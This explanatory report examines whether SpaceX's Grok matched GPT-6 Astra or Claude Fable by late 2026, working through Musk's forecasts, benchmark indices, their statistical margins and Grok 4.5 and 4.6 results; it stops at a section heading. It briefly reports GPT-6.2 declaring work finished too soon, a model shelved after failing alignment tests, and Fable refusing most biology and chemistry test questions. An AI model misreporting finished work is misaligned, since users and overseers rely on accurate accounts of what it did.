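# Did SpaceX release a Grok model at the level of GPT-6 or Claude Fable by late 2026?

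## What did Musk predict in September 2026, and by when?

Grok is a family of AI models made by a unit of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. On 24 September 2026, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX might have a model as good as the best of OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models within two to three months, and might lead the whole field in about six. That put the deadline for matching them between 24 November and 24 December 2026. On 6 December, the earlier date had passed and the later one was eighteen days away.

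Musk named two models, GPT-6 and Fable. In September, "GPT-6" meant GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's strongest public model. Claude Fable is Anthropic's most capable line of generally available models, which began with Fable 5 in June 2026. Musk has compared the less ambitious Grok versions to Claude Opus, another Anthropic line.

### SpaceX's AI unit

Musk founded xAI, the developer of Grok, as a separate company in July 2023, with co-founders from DeepMind, Google and OpenAI. SpaceX acquired it in February 2026, according to Fortune (2026). In May, xAI stopped being a separate company and became part of SpaceX under the name SpaceXAI. A Chinese commentary, 数字力场's *马斯克做不好AI，但马斯克已超越AI* (2026), treats this as the end of a failure. It recalls that Musk publicly admitted in March, about six months before his September forecast, that xAI had gone wrong from the start and needed rebuilding from the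 foundations. It adds that in June the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun told CNBC that xAI had more or less failed because its founding team had left.

As part of the rebuilding, SpaceX announced in June that it would pay $60 billion for the company behind Cursor, an AI tool for writing code. The deal closed in August, two days after the release of Grok 4.6, and Cursor's staff said they would join SpaceX's AI unit. The newsletter The Signal called the purchase the biggest acquisition of a start-up on record.

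Musk then said the unit's name would change again. Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) reported that when a user on X asked about renaming SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI on 4 October, Musk answered "Yes, we will make that change". "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term President Trump had told the UN General Assembly he wanted in place of "artificial intelligence". Musk gave no timetable, and the unit's account on X still had the old name when Reuters published. The headline of Fox Business's *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026), however, presented the change as already made. xAI, SpaceXAI and SpaceXSI are all names for the same developer.

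### The posts of 24 September

Musk wrote that he was cautiously optimistic that SpaceX would have a model of the Fable or GPT-6 class in two to three months. He made the forecast on a Thursday, shortly before a White House state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The two fullest accounts of his posts are Forbes Italia's *Musk sfida OpenAI e Anthropic* (2026) and *马斯克：若保持强劲加速度，SpaceXAI约6个月后就能领跑* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家). They agree closely, but both are translations, so they are a better guide to Musk's meaning than to his exact words.

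A user immediately objected that SpaceX's AI unit was finished because Anthropic and OpenAI would have something better in two or three months. Musk replied that SpaceX would keep accelerating. He said its AI effort was only three years old, compared with six years for Anthropic and ten for OpenAI, and that SpaceX would take pole position in about six months if its second derivative stayed strong. Six months from the day of the post is about 24 March 2027, though Musk's "about" allows for a few weeks' difference.

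"Second derivative" is a term from calculus. If a number measures how capable a lab's best model is, the first derivative is how fast that number rises, and the second derivative is how fast that speed changes. A lab with a positive second derivative gains more each month than it did the month before. This matters to a lab that starts behind. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on some scale and improves by 3 points every month. The follower's best model starts at 88 and gains 3 points in the first month, 4 in the second, 5 in the third, and so on.

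| Months elapsed | Leader's score | Follower's gain that month | Follower's score | Follower's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 88 | 12 behind |
| 1 | 103 | 3 | 91 | 12 behind |
| 2 | 106 | 4 | 95 | 11 behind |
| 3 | 109 | 5 | 100 | 9 behind |
| 4 | 112 | 6 | 106 | 6 behind |
| 5 | 115 | 7 | 113 | 2 behind |
| 6 | 118 | 8 | 121 | 3 ahead |

After three months the follower reaches 100, where the leader started. This corresponds to Musk's forecast about GPT-6 and Fable, which both existed when he made it. But the leader is at 109 by then, which was the user's point. Musk and the critic could both be right about December. Their disagreement is about the following three months, when the follower in the table goes from 9 points behind to 3 points ahead.

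The example also shows how much the prediction depends on Musk's "if". If the follower's monthly gain stops growing after month three and stays at 5 points, the follower is still 3 points behind at month six and draws level halfway through month eight. If the leader accelerates in the same way, gaining 3 points, then 4, then 5, the gap stays at 12. So SpaceX needs a second derivative that is larger than OpenAI's and Anthropic's, not just a strong one, and Musk's reply, as reported, dealt only with SpaceX's.

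Musk's comparison of the companies' ages is weak evidence for his prediction. It shows that SpaceX's AI unit has progressed quickly on average since 2023, but a newcomer can move fast at first because others have already found out what works, and that advantage shrinks as it catches up. Musk had made the same comparison in May, according to IBTimes UK's *'xAI Is Half The Age Of Anthropic, OpenAI Is Four Times Older'*, but then he asked critics to wait three years to see where things stood. In September he predicted that SpaceX would take the lead in six months.

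Musk's better argument is about computing power. He added that hardware is hard, that bringing huge amounts of computing capacity into service quickly is harder still, and that SpaceX had shown it could do this. InternetUA's *Ілон Маск назвав терміни виходу ШІ рівня GPT-6 і Claude Fable* (2026) cites figures from Barron's that SpaceX had about 1.4 gigawatts of AI computing capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and planned to have 10 gigawatts in 2027. That would be a sevenfold increase, which would allow larger models and longer training. But SpaceX also rents computing power to other companies, including Anthropic and Google according to Fortune, so some of its capacity helps a lab that Grok is supposed to overtake.

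Another of Musk's remarks in the exchange pulls in a different direction. Once a model is far more intelligent than a class of tasks requires, he wrote, the extra intelligence is useless, and nobody needs a toaster with the mind of Newton. That may well be true of many everyday uses. It is an argument for not minding much who has the cleverest model, which sits oddly beside a forecast of having it. (There is another tension. In the same month, Forbes Italia noted, Musk had backed a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI development needed to slow down.)

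Musk hedged both forecasts. "Cautiously optimistic" implies that he thought success more likely than not, perhaps only slightly, and his claim about pole position was conditional. The 24 December deadline was a week earlier than one he had already set in 2026, when he claimed that xAI would "catch up this year", as the news site Teslarati reported. Musk has a long record of technology forecasts that did not come true on time.

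### Having a model and releasing one

In both of the fuller accounts, Musk spoke of SpaceX *having* a model, and IT之家 glossed the verb in brackets as "developed". Some of the press reported this as a plan to release one. The Russian site iXBT ran a headline saying that SpaceX was going to release AI of this level in two to three months, but according to the first sentence of the article, Musk predicted only that the company would be able to create it (Jin, 2026, *SpaceX собирается выпустить ИИ уровня GPT-6 и Claude Fable*). The Ukrainian site InternetUA said in its headline that Musk had named the dates when such a model would come out, but stated in the article that this was his own forecast and not a confirmed launch date.

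The difference matters because a model can exist for quite a while before anyone outside the company uses it. A model contains a large set of parameters, adjustable numbers whose count is a rough measure of its size. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, sets those numbers by having the model learn from a very large body of data. Later stages include supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model on chosen examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. The developer can then run the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing models. A model can finish every stage in-house, match GPT-6 Astra on the company's own benchmark runs, and still remain unreleased while the company tests its safety or secures enough computing power to serve the public.

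An unreleased model would satisfy the literal wording of Musk's forecast, but nobody outside SpaceX could check it, and Musk could declare success based on internal results alone. Outsiders can date and test a release, but requiring one sets a stricter standard than Musk did. If SpaceX released no such model by 24 December, that would not by itself prove the literal forecast wrong.

### Which Grok did Musk have in mind?

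Neither account of the posts of 24 September has Musk naming a version of Grok. Ten days earlier, however, he had gone through the coming versions one by one in replies to users on X, which IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026) reported the next day:

- Grok 4.7 was roughly as capable as Anthropic's Opus 5.0, and not as capable as Opus 5.1. SpaceX still had to fix its multimodal performance, meaning its handling of images and other material besides text.
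- Grok 4.8 would be a clear improvement.
- Grok 4.9 might be on a par with OpenAI's Astra or Anthropic's Fable.
- Grok 5 might surpass everything then in existence.

Another user asked how close Grok 4.8 would come to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Musk answered that this would be Grok 5. IT之家 also noted that Musk had said earlier that Grok 4.8 had 2.5 trillion parameters, that SpaceX was training it with new software written in the programming language C++, and that the training would finish that same week.

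Grok 4.9 seems the most likely candidate on this list for the model "of the Fable or GPT-6 class" in the 24 September forecast. Grok 5 fits the second forecast, of taking the lead by about March 2027, though surpassing everything that existed in September is easier than leading six months later.

SpaceX launched Grok 4.7 on 21 September, three days before the forecast (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). If the forecast meant a public release, and if Musk's ranking of the versions held, SpaceX had only 94 days from that launch to get past Grok 4.8 to Grok 4.9 by 24 December. If it meant only having the model, SpaceX had to finish training Grok 4.9 by then but could release it later. Meeting the deadline depended largely on whether Grok 4.9 was a new model with its own pretraining, which takes far longer than another round of fine-tuning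 and reinforcement learning on top of Grok 4.8. Musk did not specify which in the replies that IT之家 reported.

Musk may also have changed his mind about Grok 4.8. Its training was due to end in the week of 14 September, so by the 24th he could have seen early results good enough to persuade him that it would reach the level he had expected of Grok 4.9. That would make the forecast much easier to meet, because it would require one release instead of two. But this is a guess about what Musk had seen, whereas he had himself ranked Grok 4.9 level with Astra and Fable ten days earlier.

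## What would count as a model at the level of GPT-6 or Claude Fable?

When Musk made his forecast, the current versions were GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra two days later to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users due to get access "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, called it OpenAI's Fable competitor. Both models cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

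"Fable" without a number could also mean Fable 5, released on 9 June (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Anthropic withdrew it three days later because of a US export-control order and restored it afterwards. But by late September, Fable 5.1 was the better model and the one Anthropic was promoting.

Both companies had released stronger models before the earlier of Musk's two deadlines, 24 November.

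| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 |
| 3 September | OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra |
| 24 September | Musk makes his forecast |
| By 10 November | Anthropic has Claude Opus 5.5 on sale |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |
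| 24 November | Two months after the forecast |
| 24 December | Three months after the forecast |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes improvements in coding, reasoning and vision. Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that the price fell by 20%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the efficient one for everyday work. According to Rojas (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, OpenAI released both on 17 November.

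Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) says that OpenAI did release the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra.

### September's models, December's models or unreleased ones?

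SpaceX could reach "the level of GPT-6 or Fable" in three senses:

- Grok matches GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.1, the models that existed when Musk made the forecast.
- Grok matches the best public models on the day it comes out. Since 17 November these have included GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2.
- Grok matches the best models that OpenAI and Anthropic have, including those they have not released.

The wording of the forecast supports reading it as a forecast about matching the September models. Musk named two existing products, and in September he could not have known how good GPT-6.2 would be. His separate forecast about taking the lead would add little if the first one meant matching the best model at the time. People in the field also used "Fable" as a fixed standard. In the summer, Musk predicted that China would probably have a rival to Fable 5 in the first quarter of 2027, and Jie Tang, founder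 of the Chinese company Z.ai, answered that it "won't take that long". Tom's Hardware's *CEO of Chinese Anthropic rival tells Elon Musk* described the rival as a "Fable 5-class" model. Musk and Tang were discussing when China would reach a known level, regardless of what Anthropic might have by then.

The word "or" matters too: SpaceX needs to match only one of the two.

Matching the best public models on release day is harder, because the leading model changes often. The research institute Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led its capabilities index for roughly a year after March 2023, but the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted only a little over three months. The leading models will therefore probably change during a forecast of two to three months. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures,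 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, and 9 points above it on a test of scientific computing. A Grok model that equalled GPT-6 Astra in December would trail GPT-6.2 Astra by about those margins on the same tests.

Outsiders cannot use unreleased models as the standard, because they cannot test them. Anthropic's restricted Mythos line is a partial exception, but it sets no higher standard for general ability. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, and that Mythos only has looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the September pair the same way.

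### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The most convenient single number for comparing models is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that runs the same tests on every model. Version 5.0.1, current since November 2026, combines results from nine tests.

| Category | Test | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Produce documents for long business projects | 15% |
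| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Carry out office routines across simulated apps | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change open-source software well enough for its maintainers to accept the change | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete computing tasks by typing commands | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Complete research tasks by typing commands | 15% |
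| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve difficult physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Answer factual questions without inventing answers | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answer 1,000 very hard academic questions | 10% |

The index is the weighted average of the nine scores, so ten extra points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 raise it by one point. AA-Briefcase produces a rating instead of a percentage, so Artificial Analysis converts it by subtracting 500, dividing by 2,000 and limiting the result to between 0 and 1. A rating of 1,500 becomes 50%, and an extra 100 rating points raise the index by 0.75 points.

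A one-point lead on the index is weak evidence that one model is better, because the number of tasks limits the precision of the scores. If the tasks in a test are a random sample of those it could have contained, the standard error of a model's average is at most 50/√*n* percentage points, where *n* is the number of tasks. That is about 6 points for the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0 and less than 1 point for the 3,000 questions of AA-Omniscience. If the tests are weighted as they are in the index and their errors are independent, the standard error for the whole index is at most about 1.7 points, and the 95% margin is at most a little over 3 points either way. This ceiling is rough because it treats the AA-Briefcase rating like an ordinary percentage, and some of the error cancels when two models take the same tests.

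Grading is another source of error. AI models mark many of the answers, and on AA-Briefcase they also compare pairs of documents. To limit favouritism towards models from a judge's own developer, Artificial Analysis draws each judge from a panel of three models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The panel has no Grok model, so any remaining favouritism probably works slightly against Grok.

The index also changes often. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed nine tests in version 4.1. GDPval-AA, which covers professional tasks, had the largest weight, at 20%. By October, when version 5.0 appeared, five of the nine tests had been dropped and the other four replaced with new versions. Grading changes too. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that new grading models had raised scores slightly in version 4.1.1, where Claude Opus 5 led with 63.

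Scores from different versions of the index are therefore not comparable. Fable 5.1 scored 65.7 on version 4.1.1. *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), from the software directory TrustList, reports a score of 65 for Fable 5.2 on 10 November, after the index had moved to version 5. Fable 5.2 ranked first among the 74 models compared, and its lower score did not mean it was worse than Fable 5.1. The machine-learning researcher Raschka keeps a separate entry for each version of the index in an online gallery of models, which avoids this problem.

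### How a tie can hide a large gap

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, has an example of two models that score about the same on the index but far apart on another benchmark. On version 4.1.1 of the index, GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 60.9, which is practically a tie. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which version 4.1.1 did not include, Astra scored 57.9% and Sol 37.3%, a difference equivalent to 13 or 14 of the 66 tasks.

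The tie could have survived even if the index had included Terminal-Bench 4.0. At a weight of 10%, Astra's 20.6-point lead would be worth 2.1 points on the index, and Sol could cancel that by scoring 14 points higher than Astra on a test weighted at 15%. Because the index is an average, a high score on factual knowledge can offset a low score on long coding tasks.

Version 5 makes this particular tie less likely because it includes a second test on which the two models differ greatly.

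| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gap | Weight in version 5.0.1 | Effect on the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 37.3% | 20.6 | 10% | 2.1 points |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 64.6% | 22.4% | 42.2 | 15% | 6.3 points |

Together these tests would put Astra 8.4 points ahead, if the other seven came out even. (OpenAI's scores come from its own set-up, so Artificial Analysis would not get exactly the same figures.)

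Claude Opus 5 scored 63.1 on the old index (version 4.1.1), above GPT-6 Astra. Ten days before his forecast, Musk called Grok 4.7 roughly as capable as Opus 5.0. If he had been judging by that index, Grok would already have been at the level of GPT-6, and he would have had nothing to forecast. He must have had in mind some ability that the index didn't measure. It may have been the ability to complete long tasks, since Opus 5 scored 30.0% on Terminal-Bench-Science, less than half of Astra's score.

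### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI combines benchmarks differently. Instead of averaging a fixed set of tests, it estimates how capable each model is and how difficult each benchmark is, and places both on one scale. In the simplest form of this method, a model with capability *C* should score

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

on a benchmark with difficulty *D*, where *a* describes how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. With *a* = 1, a model one unit better should score 73%, and a model two units better 88%. A computer then searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

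Epoch AI's index can compare two models that took different tests, as long as other models link those tests. It can therefore compare models across years, even after everyone has stopped using the old benchmarks. A new model with few results gets an uncertain estimate. Epoch AI publishes a lower and an upper bound beside each score. Vyas's *LLM Benchmark Results* treats these as a 90% confidence interval and gives the index less weight in a combined ranking when the interval is wide. The bounds do not correct for a developer that publishes only its best results. Because the estimate is a single number, it also cannot show that a model is excellent at physics and poor at office work.

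### Leaderboards built on human votes

On a leaderboard such as the one that began as Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. If model A is rated *d* points above model B, voters should prefer A's answer with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). A lead of 100 points means A wins 64% of the time. A lead of 10 points means A wins 51.4% of the time, and it takes about 4,600 direct votes to shrink the 95% margin of error to the 1.4-point gap between that and an even split.

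More votes reduce this error but do not change what visitors base their votes on. Visitors tend to ask short questions and can judge an answer's tone and layout more easily than its correctness, so a high rating is weak evidence that a model can do a day-long programming job. Developers can also get a higher rating by entering several unreleased variants and publishing the best. If a company enters ten equally good variants, each with a standard error of 10 rating points, the highest rating will on average be about 15 points too high.

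Artificial Analysis uses the same mathematics for AA-Briefcase, with AI judges in place of visitors. Its version also accounts for some judges being less reliable than others.

### Tests of coding and long tasks

Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives a model a computer and a job, such as processing data, administering a system or training another model. The model gets credit only if it passes all of the job's automatic checks. Artificial Analysis allows up to 500 steps per attempt, runs each job three times, for 198 attempts in total, and averages the results. If the attempts were independent, the 95% margin for a score near 50% would be about 7 points either way. But a model that fails a job once is likely to fail it again, so the true margin is larger, up to 12 points. GPT-6 Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 on this test, 57.9% to 55.8%, amounts to little more than one job, which is too small to show which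 model is better.

FrontierCode 2.0 also checks the quality of the code. The software company Cognition built its 132 tasks with maintainers of open-source projects. A change that fails any essential check scores zero, and so does an attempt in which the model looked up the solution. An AI judge gives other attempts partial credit based on a list of criteria.

The evaluation organisation METR measures how long a task a model can handle. It records how long skilled people take over each task, then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. A horizon of eight hours means the model should succeed at half of the tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, however long the model itself takes. The margins of error are wide for the best models, because few tasks are long enough for them to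 fail and each one has a large effect on the result.

Scores on all of these tests depend on how the tester runs the model. Most models now have an effort setting, which controls how much they reason before they answer. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra shows each model's best score at any setting, regardless of cost. On a coding test run by Cursor, Fable 5 scored 70.5% at its maximum setting and cost $17.32 per task, while Opus 5 scored 70% and cost $8.23, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus* from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

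Limits on the number of steps also affect scores. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on a test in which models attack recent versions of the Chrome browser, and 11.5% when OpenAI relaxed the limits.

Models can score higher on a benchmark if they have learned from material that overlaps with it. OpenAI worried that its models might have seen the older software flaws in a public test called ExploitBench, so it built a new version from flaws of the previous three months. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the public test but 39.0% on the new one, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Prior exposure may not explain the whole drop, since some of the new flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules. Still, a perfect score on a public benchmark doesn't guarantee a high score on new problems. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its test questions private to reduce the risk that models have already seen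 them.

Fable is also hard to compare with other models because its safeguards sometimes block a request or pass it to a weaker model. OpenAI left Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 out of three biology and chemistry comparisons because the models refused most of the questions, and Newsroom America noted that Fable 5.2's results on Agents' Last Exam exclude nine tasks that used a fallback model. A Grok model with looser safeguards could beat Fable on such tasks without being more capable.

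A model with good scores can still be frustrating to use. Keverenge reported that GPT-6.2 had impressive benchmark results, but that early testers complained that it got stuck in unproductive loops and declared work finished too soon. OpenAI replied that some of the testers had missed last-minute improvements.

### A definition of parity

A public Grok model reaches parity if independent tests put it level with or ahead of GPT-6 Astra, or level with or ahead of Fable 5.1, on both of these measures:

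- the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with both scores from the same release of version 5, where "level" means no more than 3 points behind;
- long tasks, for which Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 are the most useful tests, where "level" means no more than 7 points behind on each.

Grok has to match the same rival on every measure, so equalling Fable 5.1 on the index and GPT-6 Astra on the long tasks would not count. The margins are a matter of judgement, but they are wide enough that a model at its rival's level should seldom fall outside them by chance. They would still exclude GPT-5.6 Sol, which tied with GPT-6 Astra on the old index but fell far behind it on long tasks. If independent scores are missing, SpaceX's own results still count as evidence of parity, but they are weaker because SpaceX chooses the settings and which results to publish.

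## How close had Grok come before the forecast?

In early June 2026, SpaceX's current model, Grok 4.3, scored 38 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Claude Fable 5, released that month, scored 60. SpaceX cut this 22-point gap to 6 points with Grok 4.5, released on 8 July, and to 1 point with Grok 4.6, released on 12 August.

### Grok 4.5

Grok 4.5 has 1.5 trillion parameters, three times as many as Grok 4.3. When the base model finished training, Musk wrote on X that it had received "a lot of Cursor data" in a supplementary stage. This data shows how programmers and AI agents work on real software. The model then went through reinforcement learning on hundreds of thousands of tasks, mostly in software engineering, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.5 is so cheap compared to Fable 5 and GPT 5.5* (2026).

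SpaceX did not aim to make Grok 4.5 the strongest model available. *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* (Constantin, 2026) describes an internal memo, first reported by The Information, that compared it with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Anthropic was already selling a stronger model than Opus 4.8, and OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 widely. Musk called Grok 4.5 "an Opus-class model", but faster and cheaper. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), SpaceX's AI unit did not claim that the model beat its rivals' largest and latest models.

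The coding results at launch were uneven:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | DeepSWE 1.1 | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 84.3% | 70% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% | 67% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 59% | 69.2% |
| Grok 4.5 | 83.3% | 53% | 64.7% |

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, an older version of the command-line test, Grok 4.5 was one point behind Fable 5. On DeepSWE and SWE-Bench Pro, where a model has to solve problems in existing software projects, it was 16 or 17 points behind Fable 5. It was also behind Opus 4.8 on both, so "Opus-class" slightly overstated its coding ability.

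Grok 4.5 did better in an independent ranking. Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) put it behind only Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which made SpaceX third among developers, ahead of Google. Three launches then pushed Grok 4.5 from fourth place to seventh in nine days. By 17 July, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 59, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot 57 and GPT-5.6 Terra 55, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026).

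Grok 4.5's clearest advantage was cost. It cost $0.31 per task to run on the index, about a ninth of Fable 5's $2.75. On Artificial Analysis's separate index for coding agents, which tests a model together with the program that runs it, Grok 4.5 scored 76 and Fable 5 scored 77. Grok used about a quarter as many tokens and cost $2.49 per task, compared with $11.80 for Fable 5.

Grok 4.5 also gave wrong answers more often than Grok 4.3, a weakness that matters for unsupervised work. It answered 52% of the factual questions in AA-Omniscience correctly, up from 35% for Grok 4.3, but its hallucination rate rose from 25% to 54%. That rate is the share of questions not answered correctly on which a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Grok 4.5 was therefore wrong on about 26% of all the questions (54% of the remaining 48%), compared with about 16% for Grok 4.3.

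### Musk's concession about Anthropic

The day after the launch, a user on X suggested that Musk could "kill" Anthropic, which rents computing power from SpaceX. Musk answered that he would never cut Anthropic off in a way that hurt it badly. He admitted that he had been wrong about the company and wrote that it was "obviously currently the leader in AI" and that "No company has released a model as good as Mythos/Fable". *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (Zimmermann, 2026) contrasts this with his remark in September 2025 that winning had never been a possible outcome for Anthropic.

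The concession is good evidence of how Musk ranked Grok 4.5, because he had a commercial reason to rank it higher. It also shows that, eleven weeks before his forecast, he was already treating Fable as the standard to reach. He expected that standard to rise, adding that Anthropic would undoubtedly have "Mythos 2" ready soon.

### Grok 4.6

Grok 4.6 came out five weeks after Grok 4.5. It has the same number of parameters, and SpaceX did not pretrain a new model for it. According to xAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), it had a longer supplementary training run than Grok 4.5 had, with more engineering data and AI-written explanations of technical concepts. Grok 4.5 then produced new worked examples for supervised fine-tuning, and automatic checks removed the bad ones. The last stage was reinforcement learning on tasks that included office work, web development and computer-aided design.

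Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Grok 4.6 a score of 61, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and behind Claude Fable 5 at 62 and Claude Opus 5 at 63. Grok 4.6 scored 5 points higher than Grok 4.5, which got 56 in the same comparison. Grok 4.5 had scored 54 in July, but Fable 5 and Sol had also gained two points since then, so measuring from the July score would overstate Grok's improvement.

SpaceX kept the price at $2 per million input tokens, which the model reads, and $6 per million output tokens, which it writes. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5 and $30, and Fable 5 cost $10 and $50. A job that reads a million tokens across requests of ordinary length and writes 100,000 would cost $2.60 with Grok 4.6, $8 with Sol and $15 with Fable 5, if all three used the same number of tokens.

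Grok 4.6 used at least 30% more tokens per run than its predecessor, Grok 4.5, and cost about twice as much per task, according to *Grok 4.6 catches up on benchmarks but loses its edge*, an automated summary of a video review by the developer Theo. It was still much cheaper than Fable 5, at $0.84 per task on the index compared with $3.14. On AA-Briefcase, which tests long office jobs, it needed about half as many turns as Opus 5 and a quarter of the input tokens.

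### Did Grok 4.6 already have "Fable 5-level intelligence"?

The claim that Grok reached Fable's level in August comes from the headline of a press report. Hall (2026), in *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*, attributed it to SpaceX's AI unit, but the unit claimed less on its launch page. There it claimed "frontier intelligence" on several coding and office-work benchmarks, and a match with GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis index. It did not claim to match Fable 5, and its own chart showed Fable 5 one point ahead. Musk's forecast in September would also make little sense if Grok had already reached Fable's level.

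Artificial Analysis did use the term "Fable 5-tier", but only for Grok 4.6's result on AA-Briefcase.

The scores that SpaceX published show where the comparison with Fable 5 holds:

| Test | Kind of work | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 (rating) | Professional tasks | 1526 | 1753 | 1728 | 1741 |
| AA-Briefcase (rating) | Long office projects | 1313 | 1577 | 1502 | 1574 |
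| Harvey LAB | Legal work | 12.9% | 15.8% | 2.5% | 11.3% |
| APEX-Agents | Professional tasks | 47.1% | 57.5% | 56.7% | 59.2% |
| CursorBench 3.2 | Coding | 66.7% | 69.9% | 67.2% | 70.5% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | Coding | 56.6% | 61.3% | 60.6% | 63.6% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Coding | 54% | 65.9% | 73% | 70% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Long computing tasks | 15.7% | 26% | 34.6% | 34.1% |

Grok 4.6 led Fable 5 on three of the eight tests, all three involving office or legal work. Two of those leads are practically ties. Grok's 12-point rating lead on GDPval means a judge should prefer its work 51.7% of the time, and its 3-point lead on AA-Briefcase means a rate even closer to 50%.

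Grok 4.6 trailed on all four tests of coding and computing tasks. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, it scored 8.1 points below Fable 5, which completed almost a third more tasks. When Artificial Analysis ran the older Terminal-Bench 2.1, Grok 4.6 scored 88.4%, level with the leading models. That version could hardly separate the best models because they all solved nearly nine in ten tasks, but the newer one was hard enough to show a difference.

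SpaceX published a CursorBench score for Grok 4.6 that nearly tied Fable 5's, but the score may overstate Grok's ability. According to the site *YouTube Summaries*, Cursor had left this test out of its marketing for Grok 4.5 because part of Cursor's own code had accidentally got into the training data. Grok 4.6 builds on Grok 4.5, so it probably inherited the same advantage.

The table on the launch page also leaves out Claude Opus 5, which had the highest index score at the time. Opus 5 cost half as much as Fable 5 and beat Grok 4.6 on both GDPval and AA-Briefcase, so Anthropic was still ahead even in office work, Grok's best field.

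The headline was fair about office work but overstated Grok 4.6's performance on long computing tasks. If the 7-point allowance for Terminal-Bench 4.0 in the definition of parity above also applied to Terminal-Bench 3.0, Grok 4.6 would have narrowly failed to match Fable 5.

### What users and reviewers found

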